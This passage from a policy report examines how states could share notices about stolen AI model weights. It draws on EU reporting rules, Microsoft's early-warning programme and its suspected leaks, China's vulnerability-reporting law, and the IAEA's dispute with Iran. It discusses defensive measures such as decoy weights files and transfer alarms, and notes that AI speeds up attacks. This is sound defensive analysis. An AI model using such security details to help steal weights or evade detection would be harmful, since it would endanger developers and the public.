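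It is much less clear that the laboratory would have to report the theft. The act covers severe incidents, including ones in a manufacturer's development process that could increase the cybersecurity risk to users "or other persons". The theft of a model that is good at hacking arguably fits that description. But the criteria for severity concern whether a product can still protect important data and functions, or whether malicious code could get into it or into users' systems. Ruohonen and Timmers also note that the act excludes cloud computing, which is how many people use large models. The EU could therefore receive a notice about the controllers but not about the stolen weights.

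If states borrowed the EU's delay test for breach notices, they would have to apply it separately to each kind of information. The fact of the loss, the model's name and its capabilities do not help anyone build an exploit for the controllers, so the exploit condition would not justify delaying them. Waiting for a mitigation would also make little sense, because updating the controllers fixes the laboratory's vulnerability but does not disable the thief's copy. The warning might never go out if "mitigation" meant disabling every stolen copy. If it meant the update, hospitals that the model could help attack would wait ten days for a warning while the laboratory's controllers were fixed.

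The test works much better for details of the method. If the manufacturer needs those ten days to write the update, the 72-hour condition does not apply, but the condition on partial notices probably does. The victim's government could immediately advise other laboratories to disconnect their controllers from outside networks, and explain the technique when the update is ready. Because that advice hints at the flaw, the government could hide the important step in a longer list of precautions, but some laboratories might then start with the wrong one. It would probably be better to send the plain advice under a strict label to the few organisations that run such servers.

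Some thefts involve no software flaw. If the thief bribed an administrator, the best mitigation might be a rule that two people must approve every large transfer. The EU regulation counts advice to users as a mitigation, so if an agreement between states did the same, the originator could disclose the thief's method within days. A flaw in a chip might take years to fix, so the agreement would need a date by which the originator must either release the details or justify withholding them longer.

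Details about defences need a different rule again. Once a mitigation is available, the EU regulation requires the first CSIRT to pass on the full notice. If a breach notice described the alarm that caught the thief, an update to the controllers would trigger the release of that description too, even though the update does nothing to protect the alarm. The victim's government should therefore keep such details out of any document subject to this requirement.

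### Recipients that are secure but hostile

Article 4 would not stop a breach notice from reaching the government that ordered the theft. It concerns CSIRTs that cannot protect information, and a hostile state's agency may have excellent security. The Commission's examples, tight budgets and old software, suggest that the article is about weak security, though one could argue that an agency which hands everything to its country's spies also cannot "ensure the confidentiality" of a notice.

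Even within the EU, there is concern that governments could use vulnerability information for intelligence. The Hacking Policy Council and the Cybersecurity Coalition noted that most member states have no laws or formal policies on how their governments may handle or use such information. Still, EU members have accepted the same law and a common court, and few would expect another member to be the attacker. The designers of a worldwide system could not assume the same of its members.

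An agreement on stolen weights would need a separate ground for withholding a notice from a suspected thief. Article 4's release triggers would not suit that ground, because a suspected state cannot easily prove that it does not have the weights, whereas an underfunded agency can show that it has replaced its servers. The coalition worried that judging another country's competence would cause diplomatic tension, and an accusation of theft would cause far more. The originator could avoid making an accusation by choosing whom to inform, as Article 5 of the nuclear convention allows, but a state that found it was the only one left out would understand that it was suspected.

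## Early warnings that reached attackers: Microsoft's vulnerability-sharing programme

The EU's reporting platform is too new to show whether early notices about software flaws leak. Microsoft has sent such notices since 2008 through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which tells security companies about flaws in Microsoft products shortly before Microsoft releases the fixes. Microsoft has confirmed that one member broke its confidentiality agreement, and has twice since investigated possible leaks by members.

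### What members receive and promise

Microsoft normally releases security updates on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers then study the updates to find the flaws, while many customers take weeks to install the updates. A security company that knows about a flaw in advance can have its antivirus software or firewalls ready to block attacks on the day the update comes out.

In 2012 programme members received an explanation of each flaw, a way to trigger it, advice on detecting attacks and a proof-of-concept file, according to iTnews' *Chinese firm leaked RDP exploit code*. Proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, lets a security company test its protections but also helps an attacker build a working exploit sooner.

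Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not make or sell tools for attacking networks. Microsoft's current rules also require them to declare any duty to report vulnerabilities to third parties. They must build their protections in-house and, 10 and 30 days after each monthly release, report how they used the information. These terms are much stricter than the Traffic Light Protocol's because members are bound by a contract and Microsoft can suspend or expel them.

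### The member expelled in 2012

On 13 March 2012 Microsoft released a fix for a critical flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature, which lets people control a computer from elsewhere. Two days later the company learned of public code that used the flaw to crash computers. The code appeared to match information given to MAPP members, according to Microsoft's *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012). The company knew of no public code that could use the flaw to take control of a computer, which would have been far more serious.

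The code appeared on a Chinese-language forum, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*. Seven weeks later, Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese firewall maker, from the programme. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that DPTech had breached its non-disclosure agreement.

Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* reported that Microsoft would not explain how it had traced the leak or what DPTech had done. The evidence for the breach therefore rests on Microsoft's own investigation. It is unknown whether DPTech published the code, sold it or had it stolen. The expulsion may have deterred other members, but it came too late to protect customers who had not yet installed the update.

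### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

In May 2025, at a hacking contest called Pwn2Own run by the security company Trend Micro, the researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft notified MAPP members of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft released its first updates on 8 July.

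By then the attacks had probably begun. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the earliest attempts to 7 July. It names two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and a third group, Storm-2603, which Microsoft believes with moderate confidence is based in China. Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors* reports that the security company Check Point also saw an attempt on 7 July, against a major Western government.

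The first updates did not fully fix the flaws, and Microsoft had to issue new ones later that month. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reported that attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies. The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons.

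On 25 July, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported, citing unnamed people, that Microsoft was investigating whether MAPP had leaked. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, told The Register that "a leak happened here somewhere", as quoted in Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*. He thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used its information to build the exploit.

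The dates make this plausible. On 7 July Microsoft had not yet released the update, so attackers could not have found the flaws by studying it, and no one had published the technical details that appeared later that month. The attackers must have had a private source or found the flaws themselves. But a private source need not have been a MAPP member, because Microsoft and the contest's organisers also knew about the flaws, and a hacker could have broken into the computers of anyone who did.

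In August 2025, Microsoft's spokesperson, David Cuddy, would not discuss the inquiry's findings and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". The company appears to have published no conclusion since. A leak from MAPP is therefore still unconfirmed, though it is reasonable to suspect one.

In an earlier case, also unproven, Microsoft suspected in 2021 that at least two Chinese members of the programme had leaked details of flaws in Exchange, its email server software, according to Claims Journal. A worldwide hacking campaign followed, which Microsoft blamed on Hafnium, a Chinese espionage group.

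### China's 48-hour rule

Chinese members may face a conflict between their contract with Microsoft and Chinese law. In July 2021 China's internet regulator, its Ministry of Public Security and its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect that September (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023, *Sleight of hand*). The regulations require reports of newly discovered flaws to reach the industry ministry within 48 hours, often before anyone has fixed them. They also prohibit disclosing flaws to foreign entities, according to *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future.

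China's rule, unlike the EU's 24-hour rule, also covers flaws that attackers may not have discovered. This makes the ministry's collection more valuable to an intelligence service.

It is less clear whether the rule covers information from MAPP. Claims Journal describes a duty on any company or researcher who "identifies" a vulnerability. A lawyer could argue that this excludes a member that read about a flaw in Microsoft's notice rather than discovering it, but few companies would want to make that argument to officials who asked for the notice.

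Considerable evidence indicates that the reports spread beyond the officials responsible for fixing software. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for the US Congress, concludes that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, exploits flaws submitted to the government. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* says that Cary and Del Rosso's research shows the information goes on to state-sponsored hackers. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) cites a Microsoft report suggesting that fears that the government would stockpile vulnerabilities had "likely" come true.

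These accounts all come from outside China and predate the SharePoint attacks. They make it sensible to assume that a flaw reported to the ministry may reach state hackers, but they cannot show that a MAPP member reported the SharePoint flaws or that the attackers learned of them that way. Other governments also keep some flaws for their own use. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep, and Recorded Future describes it as generally favouring disclosure.

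### What Microsoft stopped sending

Microsoft changed its rules in July 2025, and the change became public in August. Members in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government no longer receive proof-of-concept code. Cuddy said they would get a more general written description at the same time as the update, but Microsoft's current rules give them general information six hours before it. Previously, the Chinese members, of which there were at least a dozen, had received information at least 24 hours before the update.

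Members without such a reporting duty can get guidance 24 hours ahead, or five days ahead if they have a good record of sharing threat data and protecting customers. An invited group helps Microsoft test its guidance.

Six hours' notice largely removes the legal conflict. A company that receives a description at noon and has 48 hours to report it can wait until long after Microsoft has released the update. With two weeks' notice, the ministry could have the details 12 days before the update, even if the company took the full 48 hours. A company can still report sooner, so the shorter notice reduces the ministry's head start but doesn't eliminate it.

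The new rule depends on a country's law and does not require accusing any company. States could use a similar test for breach notices, restricting details about methods for any recipient whose law obliges it to give them to an intelligence service. This would avoid some of the diplomatic trouble of naming a suspected thief. But the test would need careful wording, because many governments can order officials to share information, and it would not stop a state from sharing information secretly.

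The restriction also has a drawback for defenders, because Chinese hospitals and companies that use Microsoft products and rely on local security firms may now get protection later than customers elsewhere. Dakota Cary, who studies China at the security company SentinelOne, still welcomed the change because Chinese members of the programme have to respond to their government's incentives.

### When disclosure helps defenders

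Security experts disagree about secrecy partly because they have different situations in mind. Programmers often argue that publishing a system's details makes it safer, since more people can find and fix its faults. Soldiers assume that publishing a defence plan helps the enemy. In Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire accounts for both views by asking how much disclosure helps attackers and, separately, how much it helps defenders. The two answers give four cases:

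| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: the information is already widely available | Open source: outsiders can improve the defence |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military and intelligence: secrecy is best | Information sharing: disclosure has large benefits and large risks |

In a breach notice, most details about defences fit the military secrets case, while details of an attack method that exploits a flaw common to several AI developers fit the information sharing case. The model's name and capabilities are closest to the open source case.

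Swire also considers how often an attacker can try. A hidden trap works well against someone who has never seen it, but much less well against someone who can return repeatedly and learn from each failure. Attackers can easily test firewalls and mass-market software as often as they like, so secrecy protects these products less than it protects a military base.

Both situations occur in an AI laboratory. An attacker can buy the same server equipment as the laboratory and search it privately for flaws, so hiding a flaw from other customers may gain only a little time. A fake weights file is more like the trap, because the thief may get only one chance to copy the real files. Secrecy about which files are fake could therefore decide whether the theft succeeds.

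In Swire's model, disclosure is most useful when many outsiders need to protect themselves, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and no authority can order them to act. Only part of this applies to AI developers. They are few enough that a government can contact each one privately, but it usually cannot order a foreign developer to disconnect its servers.

### What records of attacks show

Evidence on how much disclosure helps attackers is scarce, and the best-known studies are old. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used records from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They randomly chose 328 vulnerabilities and counted attempts to exploit them by comparing the traffic with known attack patterns. The records covered nine periods of about a week each between November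 2002 and December 2003.

The researchers compared flaws that were still secret, flaws that were public but had no fix, and flaws with a fix. Their first method compared how attacks on a flaw changed after publication with how attacks on secret flaws changed over the same period. Their second was a statistical model that allowed for lasting differences between flaws, such as some being easier to exploit. The estimates, in attacks per computer per day, differ a good deal:

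| Change | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a secret flaw without a fix | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| Releasing a fix for a published flaw | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Releasing a fix for a secret flaw | +0.25 | +0.28 |

With both methods, publication without a fix appears to lead to more attacks, though one estimate is almost seven times the other. The results conflict on whether fixing a published flaw reduces attacks. In a third model, which also allowed for time since publication, a fix prevented about 31 attacks per computer per day. That figure is hard to take literally, since the average flaw in the sample attracted fewer than one. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few heavily attacked ones could easily sway the results.

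The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication for flaws published without a fix, but only 16 days after for flaws published with one. Arora and colleagues inferred that the fix had given attackers new information. A government that releases details of the attack method once an update exists should therefore expect attacks on anyone slow to install the update.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, analysed a much larger set of records, which their summary for LSE Business Review puts at 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws first disclosed privately to the software maker or security companies.

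Immediate public disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the firms. But the attacks also ended sooner, and their total number was about the same. The researchers think public disclosure hurried defenders as well, so attackers gave up on the flaw earlier. The effect of public disclosure was larger when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all.

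Ordinary companies might accept the same number of attacks over a shorter period. For AI developers, this would be worse if the early attacks came before they had closed the flaw, because one successful theft is enough and nobody can reverse it. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, cites work by Browne and colleagues that also found exploits concentrated in the early period. The total number grew roughly with the square root of time since disclosure, so as many exploits would occur in the first week as in the next three weeks together. Arora and colleagues point out, however, that this work used a very small sample.

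None of these studies observed a state trying to steal one particular company's secrets. Honeypots mostly attract attackers who try the same attack on thousands of computers, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their data miss targeted attacks. A state that already wants a laboratory's weights may need only one leaked technique, and might use it so carefully that the attack triggers no alert.

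### The case for openness

Keeping a flaw secret does little good if attackers already know about it. In 37 of the 153 cases in Arora and colleagues' data where a flaw was attacked during an observation period, the flaw was still secret. Some attackers had apparently found these flaws independently, although some attacks may have been misidentified, because a pattern that identifies one attack can sometimes match another. The SharePoint attackers also knew about the flaws before the public did, so a public warning on 7 July would have revealed little to them about how to break in.

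A public warning before any update existed could have helped the people who ran the servers. Microsoft later advised customers who could not turn on certain protections to consider disconnecting their servers from the internet, which they could have done without an update. But a public warning would also have alerted attackers who did not know about the flaws, so whether it would have done more good than harm depends on how quickly customers would have acted.

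Swire compared hackers with investors, who compete to find information that others have missed. In an exchange on his blog, the security writer Adam Shostack suggested that a hacker needs only enough information to begin, because failed attempts supply the rest. Swire replied that, if this was right, there would be "less reason not to disclose".

Both were thinking of attackers in general. After a theft of weights, the thief knows the method but a rival intelligence service or criminal gang may not, so secrecy can still prevent a second theft. This works only if the other developers at risk use the time to protect themselves, which they cannot do unless somebody tells them how.

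### How AI changes the time available

AI reduces how long secrecy can delay attackers. Microsoft (2026), in its annual *Digital Defense Report*, says AI has compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes". The phrase covers finding, analysing and responding to threats in general. It is not a measured average of the time between publishing a flaw and the first exploit, so it is not comparable with the 16 days in Arora and colleagues' study.

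State hackers already use AI to work faster. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how a group called Storm-0940 used ARTEX, a system of AI agents, to speed up an attack through ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software. The attackers then misused application credentials in the Microsoft 365 accounts of other organisations. This is direct evidence that AI sped up a campaign, but it doesn't show how long an AI takes to turn a published flaw into an exploit.

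Suppose a manufacturer publishes a flaw together with an update, and an AI developer needs ten days to test and install the update. If the first attack comes after 16 days, the developer has been protected for six days. But if an AI system helps an attacker build an exploit in one day, the developer is exposed for nine days. Confidential notice ten days before publication would prevent that exposure, unless the notice leaked.

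AI also makes it harder to write a harmless description. Microsoft's main restriction on Chinese members was to replace proof-of-concept code with general text. This works best when an expert needs several weeks to turn the text into code. If an AI system can do it in an afternoon, the restriction protects much less, and even six hours' notice might be enough to prepare an attack. A government writing a breach notice should therefore test its description by asking a capable model, running on a computer that cannot send data outside, to work out the missing details.

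The AI systems that help attackers also help defenders find flaws, write updates and search their records for intrusions. AI will help attackers more where repairs depend on slow physical work, such as replacing a chip, or on an administrator's permission to shut down an important service. It will help defenders more where they can install an automatic update within hours. In either case, a warning is more useful if it includes an immediate protective step, even a crude one such as disconnecting a controller. Faster discovery also makes it more likely that another attacker will find the flaw independently, so a long delay in issuing a warning becomes harder to justify.

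### The arithmetic of wide sharing

Each additional recipient can protect more systems but also makes a leak more likely. If each of *n* recipients independently leaks with probability *p*, the chance that none leaks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Number of recipients | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, such as a few close allies | 0.5% | 5% | 23% |
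| 27, the number of EU member states | 3% | 24% | 75% |
| 145, the number of states in the IAEA's trafficking database | 14% | 77% | 99.9% |

These values of *p* are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the true one. MAPP shows why it is hard to measure. If a dozen members each had a 1% chance of leaking each monthly notice, there should have been one or two leaks a year. But between 2008 and 2025, only one confirmed breach and two periods of suspicion became public. Either the chance per notice was much lower than 1%, or most leaks went unnoticed. An intelligence service that received leaked notices would try to hide the leak. A notice about stolen AI weights would also be a more attractive target than an ordinary monthly update.

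Recipients do not all have the same chance of leaking, *p*. Suppose 144 states each have a 0.1% chance and one hostile state has a 50% chance. The chance of at least one leak is about 57%, compared with about 13% without the hostile state. Choosing recipients carefully can matter more than reducing their number. The calculation also has to include the staff of any international body that handles the notice, since some governments suspect such bodies of leaking.

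Leaks may not be independent either. If twelve companies each had a 1% chance of leaking independently, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. If they could leak only together, through a single event such as a break-in at a shared website, it would be 1%. For a given *p*, such a shared cause makes the chance of at least one leak lower than the formula gives. But shared causes can also raise *p*. A law that forced all twelve companies to hand every notice to their government would make disclosure to that government almost certain, however careful each company was.

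The formula counts every leak equally, but the damage depends on what leaks and when. A 77% chance of a leak may be acceptable for the name of a stolen model if 145 governments need the name to prepare, but it would be reckless for a description that attackers could use to exploit a flaw that five developers have not yet fixed.

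## Secrets held by an international body: the IAEA and Iran

A state that sends a breach notice through an international body has to trust that body's staff and computers as well as the governments that read the notice. The IAEA has dealt with this problem for decades in its safeguards inspections, which check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. About 182 countries had safeguards agreements with the agency in 2024, according to UN Geneva (2025). Inspectors learn how much material a country has, where it is and how the buildings that hold it are laid out, all of which would be useful to anyone planning to bomb them. Iran has accused the agency of letting such information reach Israel, which attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

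### What the agency promises to keep secret

Iran's agreement took effect in 1974, and the agency published it as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). Article 5 requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information that it learns through safeguards. This is a stronger duty than the "appropriate measures" that states owe each other under Article 6 of the nuclear convention.

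The IAEA may not pass the information to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. Its staff may see what they need for their safeguards duties, and it may give specific information to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, as far as the agency's work requires. It may publish a summary of a country's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

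Article 8 of the agreement also allows the agency to require only the minimum information it needs. If Iran considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, it can ask inspectors to study the drawings in Iran instead of sending a copy to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, as long as the drawings remain available. A hacker who broke into the agency's computers then couldn't steal the drawings, though an inspector might still remember what they showed.

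In 1997 the Board adopted fuller secrecy rules to accompany the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Iran quoted these rules at length in a letter of complaint, which the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). A state can ask the agency to classify a document as "safeguards confidential", and the agency may not declassify it without that state's consent. Staff must keep the agency's secrets even after they leave. The protocol also provides for "managed access", which lets a state arrange with inspectors to protect sensitive details during a visit.

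### Confidential reports that leak

Iran's main complaint in 2021 was about the agency's inspection reports. According to the letter, more than 1,000 people from all the agency's member states, some of whom had already left their diplomatic posts, could read them on a website called GovAtom. Iran wanted only the Board's members to have access. The wording of Article 5 supports that demand, since the Board is the only group of governments it mentions.

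Iran also objected to the amount of detail in the agency's reports. Its detailed arrangements with the agency allow the agency to publish a list of facilities and summary amounts of material. Iran complained that the reports gave quantities in grams and described how plants were built and run.

The reports do leak. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, November 2026) quoted a confidential report on the day the agency circulated it. The reports have so many readers that it is hard to tell whether a leak came from the agency's staff or from one of the governments.

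Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* describes an earlier leak that shows why Iran and its critics disagree about the detail in IAEA reports. Reuters revealed that Iran planned to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in an underground plant at Natanz. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers allowed only a basic model there, so other governments needed this information to judge whether Iran was complying. Any air force could also learn from it where the advanced centrifuges would be.

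As early as 2005, Iran sent the IAEA a letter asking it to consider the threat of armed attacks on Iranian facilities when handling confidential information. This fear was reasonable, but a government with something to hide would also have wanted the agency's reports to be shorter.

### The accusations of 2025

On 31 May 2025, the agency accused Iran of stealing its secrets. In a confidential report to member states, it claimed to have "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly sensitive agency documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said this was incompatible with the spirit of cooperation.

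Meanwhile, Iran announced that it had seized secret Israeli files. Grossi said they seemed to concern Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the agency monitors (The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*). On 12 June, Iranian media published the first documents and accused Grossi of working with Israeli officials since 2016 to shape the agency's reporting on Iran.

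Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) describes a document about an Israeli ambassador's request for an "immediate meeting" with Grossi in May 2016. Grossi was Argentina's ambassador in Vienna at the time and did not take charge of the agency until December 2019. The request also doesn't show what either ambassador said. The Jerusalem Post reported that some of the other documents were publicly available records of Grossi's visits, and Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in them. Both newspapers are Israeli, but what is known of the documents supports their reading.

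Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. According to Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025), Iran accused the agency of divulging information about Iranian nuclear facilities that allowed Israel to strike them. But Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, did not mention leaked information in the four letters he sent Grossi between 13 and 22 June, which the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). He instead accused Grossi of ignoring warnings and failing to condemn the attacks, and so of being an accomplice. A leak would have been an obvious point to raise if Iran had proof of it.

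After the war, Iran's intelligence minister offered another explanation, alleging in a televised address that Israel had spied on the agency. The minister described photographs and personal details of Grossi and his family, supposedly from Israeli files (Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*). This would make the agency a victim of Israel rather than its partner. Even if the files are genuine, they suggest that Israel watched Grossi, not that it obtained inspection records.

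Iran has not shown that confidential safeguards information reached Israel, but no one has ruled it out. Israel's choice of targets is weak evidence of a leak, because the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow had been public knowledge for years and Israel has a capable intelligence service. The IAEA does not appear to have published an inquiry into the alleged leak, and the proof it claims to have against Iran is in a confidential report. The agency's secrecy rules make it difficult for outsiders to check either accusation.

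### Inspections since the strikes

At the end of June 2025, Iran refused Grossi's request to visit the bombed sites (Al Jazeera's *Iran hardens stance against IAEA and its chief* (2025)). An Iranian law suspending cooperation with the agency took effect on 2 July. According to the IAEA, inspectors had last checked Iran's most sensitive material, more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a few days before the first strikes. Weapons normally need uranium enriched to about 90%, which is a short step from 60%.

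Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026. Inspectors should normally check such uranium every month, but nobody outside Iran has verified it for almost a year and a half. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Grossi had told the UN Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (*UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, Al-Monitor, 2026).

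Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions permit, but refuses to discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. Its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the interruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran has also complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The reward could tempt anyone who has read the agency's files.

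The strikes and threats probably explain more of Iran's refusal than any past leak does. But a state that expects an attack has more to lose from each detail it reveals. In June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has a military reason to withhold these details, but withholding them gives other governments good reason to be suspicious.

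### When inspections help an attacker

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a general explanation for this kind of deadlock. An arms agreement has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes much easier to attack. If no level of inspection does both, the two sides will not reach an agreement.

Their mathematical model has two states. One can secretly build new weapons. The other can attack, tolerate the weapons programme or offer concessions in return for restraint. The first state will not cheat in secret if

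δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A programme costs *k* in each period and succeeds with probability λ, and success brings a gain of *G*. The factor δ is slightly below 1 because later benefits count for less. The left side is what a state that cheats stands to lose. *S* is the value the agreement saves by preventing a war or an arms race, and τ is the chance of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the programme is revealed, either by detection or by its own success.

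Suppose the two states are dividing something worth 100. War would give the inspecting state 60 and the other state 30, and destroy the remaining 10. New weapons would raise the other state's share from 30 to 80, so *G* is 50 and *S* is 10. If *k* is 1, λ is 10% and δ is 0.99, the agreement needs a detection chance of at least 33%. If spies and satellites provide only 20%, the other state has to let inspectors in.

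But inspectors may also learn things that would help in a war, such as where the air defences are weak. That makes war more attractive to the inspecting state. In this example, once inspections raise that state's expected gain from war from 60 to more than about 66, no agreement can work, because the 100 is no longer enough to give both states at least as much as they could get by breaking the agreement.

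Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which rivals could count by spying. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory.

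These cases show that leaders took the danger of exposure seriously, but this fear is hard to separate from their other motives. Iraq, for example, also had reason to keep inspectors at a distance because it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change matters too, because uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to reach an agreement.

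Coe and Vaynman argue that the conflict is worse when the facts inspectors need are in the same place as other secrets. At an AI laboratory, the records that prove a theft are likely to be in the same systems as the alarms that detected it. An investigator who reads the records to confirm what the thief took may also learn how the alarms work.

### Whether secrecy brings in more intelligence

The IAEA also receives secrets about third countries when governments pass on intelligence about possible hidden nuclear sites. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) explains that intelligence services are better at finding the first signs of such a site, while inspectors have the legitimacy to go and look. It adds that this sharing seemed to become more common during the agency's investigation of Iran.

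A government that hands over an intercepted message risks revealing that it can intercept such messages. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that governments share more when an international organisation can analyse and act on intelligence without circulating it widely. They assembled new data on intelligence that states had disclosed to the IAEA and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They concluded that stronger protection of intelligence at the agency led states to share more and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities. Carnegie and Carson (2020) report the same result in *Nuclear Proliferation*, a chapter of a later book, but this is not independent confirmation.

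The effect of secrecy on the number of suspected facilities is hard to isolate. The 1997 secrecy rules accompanied a protocol that gave inspectors more access, which could have discouraged hidden facilities by itself. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 had also given governments a new reason to share what they knew. The number of suspected facilities can fall even if the number of undeclared ones does not, because a well-hidden plant may attract no suspicion. Governments' disclosures are also hard to count, since researchers may never learn of the best-protected ones.

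Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that secrecy gives the states with the best intelligence a subtle form of influence. Those states can choose which violations to report, and the accused state may be unable to examine the evidence. To Iran, an agency that protects Israeli or American intelligence well could look much like one that works for Israel or the United States.

For stolen weights, the theory applies best when an intelligence service finds a copy on another country's servers. The service might report the copy if an international body could keep its source secret. A state whose own laboratory has lost the weights also has to worry about embarrassment and revealing its defences, and Carnegie and Carson's results provide less evidence about whether such a state would report the theft.

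### Safety techniques that rivals have shared

Governments have sometimes taught a rival how to protect dangerous technology. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) compares several American decisions about nuclear safety and security. In the early 1960s the United States wanted the Soviet Union to adopt permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. A Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech in December 1962. In the 1990s American and Russian laboratories cooperated much more closely to protect nuclear material in Russia. The United States did not give the locks to China in the 1990s or to Pakistan after 2001, though it helped Pakistan with other kinds of nuclear security.

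Ding's explanation is based on how complex the technique is and how well the scientists on both sides know each other. The early locks were simple enough for a general description to be useful. Later ones were closely integrated with the weapon, so a full explanation could have revealed how the weapon worked. To share a complex technique safely, scientists need enough contact to pass on practical knowledge without revealing secrets, and American and Russian scientists had built up that kind of contact. Recipients can also be wary, as when Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

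With so few cases, politics could explain part of the pattern. Washington had unusually good relations with Russia in the 1990s but was increasingly worried about Chinese espionage. Still, the distinction between an idea and its details is useful for a breach notice. A government could safely advise every laboratory to watch for unusually large transfers, but revealing the exact transfer size that triggers its own alarm would help intruders much more than it would help other laboratories.

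### Why the alarm may be worth more than the break-in

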